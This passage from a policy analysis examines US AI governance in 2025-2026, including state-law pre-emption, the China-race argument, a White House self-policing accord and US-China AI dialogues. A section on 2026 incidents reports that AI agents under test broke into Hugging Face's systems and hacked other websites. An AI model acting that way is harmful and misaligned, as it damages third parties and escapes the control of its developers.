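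The industry explanation therefore explains the executive branch's actions better than those of Congress. Companies may find it easier to persuade a president and a few advisers than a hundred senators who must vote in public. Krasner would say that this president agreed with the companies from the start. The record fits both accounts, because the companies' biggest successes came from an administration that had promised deregulation before it read their comments.

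### Did the argument about China change votes?

Companies did use the argument. OpenAI told the government in 2025 that a patchwork of state rules could undermine "America's leadership position", and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. True Ventures, an investment firm, said that requiring companies to assess the effects of algorithms under state law would harm American competitiveness. Joe Khawam, the former State Department attorney, listed pre-emption first among the policies that people use the race to "unlock".

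Supporters of overriding state AI laws also made arguments that didn't depend on China. CCIA's economist estimated that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. At the December panel, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, spoke mainly about conflicting definitions and the costs to small businesses. Companies that want a single set of rules have reason to ask for it whether or not China is catching up.

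Evidence that the China argument changed anyone's vote is much harder to find. R Street judged in mid-2025 that the race with China had become Congress's dominant concern about AI. If so, the argument was at its strongest when senators voted on the moratorium, yet even Cruz voted to remove it. The argument may have helped get the moratorium into the House bill, but many House Republicans wanted less regulation anyway.

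Good evidence that the China argument changed votes would be a legislator who opposed pre-emption, heard the argument and then changed sides, or a group of undecided members who came to support pre-emption after a briefing. The bargaining in 2026 suggests that supporters of pre-emption did not expect such changes. Leamer wanted to win votes with protections for children, and Obernolte and Trahan offered audits. They would not have needed to make these offers if fear of losing to China had won enough votes.

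## The incidents and negotiations of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation group METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Supporters of the shared-risk framing had long warned about systems that act against their developers' wishes, and American systems had now done so without any Chinese involvement.

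Under the advocacy coalition framework (ACF), a shock like this leads to major policy change only if an organised coalition exploits it. A reasonable standard for "major" is a binding federal duty or limit on American developers of advanced AI, or a binding agreement with another country about such systems. By early December Washington had adopted neither, but companies and both governments had responded in smaller ways.

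### Calls for restraint and a voluntary accord

Employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July. Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. He had told the Senate in 2023 that a secure lead would give America breathing room, and he was now asking companies to use some of that breathing room.

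Anthropic committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". A company can invite evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but if it slows down alone, it loses ground to its rivals. That may be why the companies promised only the first step.

Trump was dismissive at first, saying that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI, according to a *New York Times* report of 14 September cited by Rendall and colleagues. Yet on 29 September he signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and none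 of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The auditors resemble Amodei's evaluators, so his essay may have influenced the accord. But the administration had begun asking for voluntary checks before the July break-in. Trump's executive order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before its release. Agencies mainly test whether the model could help someone carry out cyber attacks, and the threshold for a "covered frontier model" is secret. Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump had postponed a similar one. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, quotes him explaining that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

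### Talks with Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel ended with the change of president. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on new talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the leaders met again in September, points out that Beijing announced the talks as a formal result of the summit while Washington issued no matching statement. The break-in came two months after the May summit, so it cannot explain why the talks began.

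Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry placed the session under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September, each government published its own version of the agreement. In the text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". The Chinese text used "AI" in both places. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. The summer's break-ins may have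 helped prompt the incident channel, though the evidence is mostly the timing.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He also wanted to keep human judgement in command of the technology. The speech was much closer to the shared-risk framing than what he had written earlier in the year, that the real threat to AI safety was any other nation setting the global standard.

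Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in 2024, but only about nuclear weapons. VOA notes that the new understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance.

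Even a clear rule might achieve little if a human only approves what a machine suggests. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless both sides define which decisions humans must make. The understanding also does not cover a civilian system that escapes its developers. Xi spoke more broadly, saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

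Trump's position was less clear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders want regulations, but on the same trip he rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says the exchange due in November was planned for the 27th and that officials were preparing it within the trade mechanism. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of the meeting, so it is unclear whether it took place and, if so, who led it and what it covered.

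Relations had also worsened by then. Washington warned American firms operating in China, and China's foreign ministry accused the United States of building a "technological iron curtain", as Gulf News reported in *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

### The offices that would have to act

Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the problem, because neither government has an institution with both technical knowledge of advanced models and the power to make decisions about them. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

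| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test advanced models | The former AI Safety Institute; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Assess cyber and intelligence threats | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other security agencies | The ministries of state security and public security |
| Approve a model's release | No agency has this general power | The Cyberspace Administration, which registers AI services |
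| Talk to the other government | The Treasury, with the State Department as a possible partner | He Lifeng's trade team and the foreign ministry |

China has more power over model releases than the United States does. Its Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments from developers of large language models. But the agency mainly oversees online information and data, and was not set up to judge whether a model might escape control. The institutes that study such dangers cannot give orders to a ministry. Several belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that does no testing of its own, so the former AI Safety Institute has no obvious counterpart in China.

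The incident channel would need many of these offices to handle an accident. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company. The American company would have to tell someone in Washington, and experts would have to establish from the agents' records that nobody had ordered the attack. An official would then have to warn Beijing, where security agencies would decide whether to believe the warning. The NSA may know most about such attacks, but its director also commands American cyber forces, so Beijing might give its assurance little weight.

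Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an attack was not deliberate. In the same article, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked the more basic questions of what counts as an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. Public statements still did not identify who sits at each end as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

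Bessent proposed exchanging testing methods, but Chinese researchers argue that they cannot judge a model's safety without access to it. In Washington that can sound like a request for American technology. The former AI Safety Institute has the best American testers, but its published assessments of how far Chinese models lag behind make it an awkward partner.

Asia Society suggests beginning with models that could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Neither government wants third parties to have that knowledge, and a Chinese safety framework of September 2025 lists these dangers along with loss of control. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Cyber attacks are a much more sensitive subject because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure. Yet the two governments started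 with a channel for AI incidents, in a year when the best-known ones were hacks.

The Treasury got the job of handling the AI talks even though it had little experience with AI and the State Department has a bureau for arms control and emerging technology. According to Asia Society, the talks grew out of trade negotiations that Bessent was already leading. In Allison's terms, the new issue went into an action channel that already worked. The same happened in Beijing, where He Lifeng oversees finance and trade, while other leaders supervise science policy and the Cyberspace Administration.

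This gave the AI talks a lead official close to the president, which the Geneva channel had lacked. It also gave them a small staff with many other duties. Because the trade mechanism also handles tariffs and other disputes, either government could easily suspend the AI talks when one of those disputes went badly.

Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva channel mainly on a lack of technical experts, which seems to overstate their importance. Trump closed the White House technology directorate whose head had led the American delegation, and better testers would probably not have stopped him. The AI Safety Institute had skilled testers, and he still changed its mission.

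### Two shocks in one year

The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive in November was a second shock. The administration responded while it was still unfolding, publishing a binding rule to stop Chinese companies from renting powerful chips abroad. By contrast, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, American AI developers had only promised to supervise themselves.

The ACF explains the contrast well. People who wanted to restrict China already had a specific remedy, a bill against such rentals that Mark Beall had recommended to the House committee on China in June 2025. Officials who wanted tighter controls also held powerful posts. People who worried about losing control of AI had proposals too, but few had the authority to adopt them, and the members of Congress who shared their concern could not act alone.

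A legal difference also explains part of the outcome. A president can change an export rule without Congress, but a general limit on what American companies develop at home would probably need a new law. Even a well-organised shared-risk coalition might therefore have got nothing binding by December. The export power has some domestic effect, since Commerce used it in June to restrict foreign access to an Anthropic model, but it does not cover what companies may build.

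There is also some doubt about who exploited the Nvidia scandal. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new chip rule, and Bessent was quarrelling with the commerce secretary at the time. If he acted mainly to win that quarrel, the episode is better evidence for bargaining among officials than for an advocacy coalition. Bessent was also in charge of talks with China, so he is hard to place in either camp.

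Policy did change a little after July, even though no organised coalition was pushing for it. Trump signed the accord two weeks after dismissing calls for regulation, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel. Both measures required almost nothing of the government. The ACF's claim still holds if it applies only to major change, but it would be impossible to disprove if its users could dismiss every small response as minor. It is fairest to keep a binding duty as the standard for major change and to reassess the claim once the new Congress has had time to act.

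The incidents also test the prediction that absorbing AGI into China policy would keep an accident with American AI from changing the coalition's beliefs. In his interview of 20 November, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use. American AI agents had carried out that year's best-known break-in. His position fits the prediction, but the accord addressed a domestic problem, and one official's interview is weak evidence.

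### Is there a shared-risk coalition?

An advocacy coalition needs shared policy core beliefs and lasting coordination. By late 2026 a growing number of powerful people were voicing the belief that humanity could lose control of AI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, bought a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer recounts. In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

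Wang and others who had the same thought proposed different remedies. He wanted researchers to leave their "default path" and build technology that gives people more power over their lives. Yassamin Ansari, the House Democrat who shared his essay, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Amodei wanted companies to slow down together, and had also spent years asking for tighter chip controls against China. The three therefore disagreed about who should act, which is a policy core belief.

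They also did little together. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's is an example of weak coordination, in the terms of the advocacy coalition framework (ACF). The accord involved all the main American developers, but Trump presided over it, and they could sign it without believing in the danger. Ansari's post supported Wang's warning but did not show that the two had ever worked together.

The best evidence of lasting coordination comes from scientists. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western researchers together to sign statements about lines that AI should never cross. The meetings, which resemble the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War, began near Ditchley Park in England and continued in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University.

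Pugwash mattered partly because some of the Americans who took arms control seriously also worked in the White House, a link the AI scientists lack. Asia Society writes that American officials, including those from the former AI Safety Institute, have not seriously engaged with China's AI safety community. None of the Chinese scientists can negotiate for their government.

A small shared-risk coalition probably exists among scientists and safety organisations, if one accepts the ACF's looser standard of coordination. The executives and legislators who warned of the risk in 2026 had not clearly joined it, and without them it had very few members with the authority to make policy. They would look more like members if they backed the same bill and still supported it after it began to hurt their interests, for example by delaying a product or driving away a donor.

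### Cooperation as part of the competition

On a more sceptical reading, the China-competition coalition absorbed these events too. Bessent said of the planned talks that China was willing to discuss AI because America was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead." On this reading, the talks are a benefit of America's lead and a reason to keep competing. Two days later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" in the AI contest.

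Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead made it easier for him to approve discussions. If Chan is right, officials who thought China was catching up would be less willing to talk, at the point when an unsafe race was more likely.

The measures also look familiar. The National Security Commission on AI had already recommended regular talks with China and human control of nuclear weapons in its 2021 plan for staying ahead, so the coalition could accept talks or a human in military decisions without changing its mind. The Treasury worked on competition and cooperation at once, since it directed the new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought the summit would not change America's choice to compete, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

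Some of the agenda went beyond that plan. The commission's talks would have covered only military AI, but Bessent proposed comparing how the two countries test advanced models before release. A channel for incidents could also cover a commercial system that nobody had meant to use as a weapon. Both items address dangers that a lead over China does not remove.

The cooperation could be real even though the United States and China compete elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963 while both went on building missiles. But in 1972 each also accepted limits on its own missile defences, and nothing Washington agreed to in 2026 would limit an American AI system. The lack of such limits is the strongest evidence that Washington absorbed AGI into its competition with China.

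A government that took the shared danger seriously might still have refused such limits. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measures of its capabilities are imprecise. Washington therefore could not easily tell whether Beijing was keeping a promise to hold back. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Asia Society instead expected a process of at least one to two years that would combine technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. It expected loss of control to be on the agenda only in the most optimistic case.

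Beijing had its own reasons for talking. China's foreign ministry said in September that it wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that China also needed good relations with Trump to prevent further export controls. Chinese officials may therefore have valued the AI talks partly as a way to protect China's chip supply.

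The US-China trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the AI exchanges continue after the truce lapses, it would suggest that both governments value them for their own sake, but if the exchanges stop along with the tariff talks, they were probably part of the trade relationship all along.
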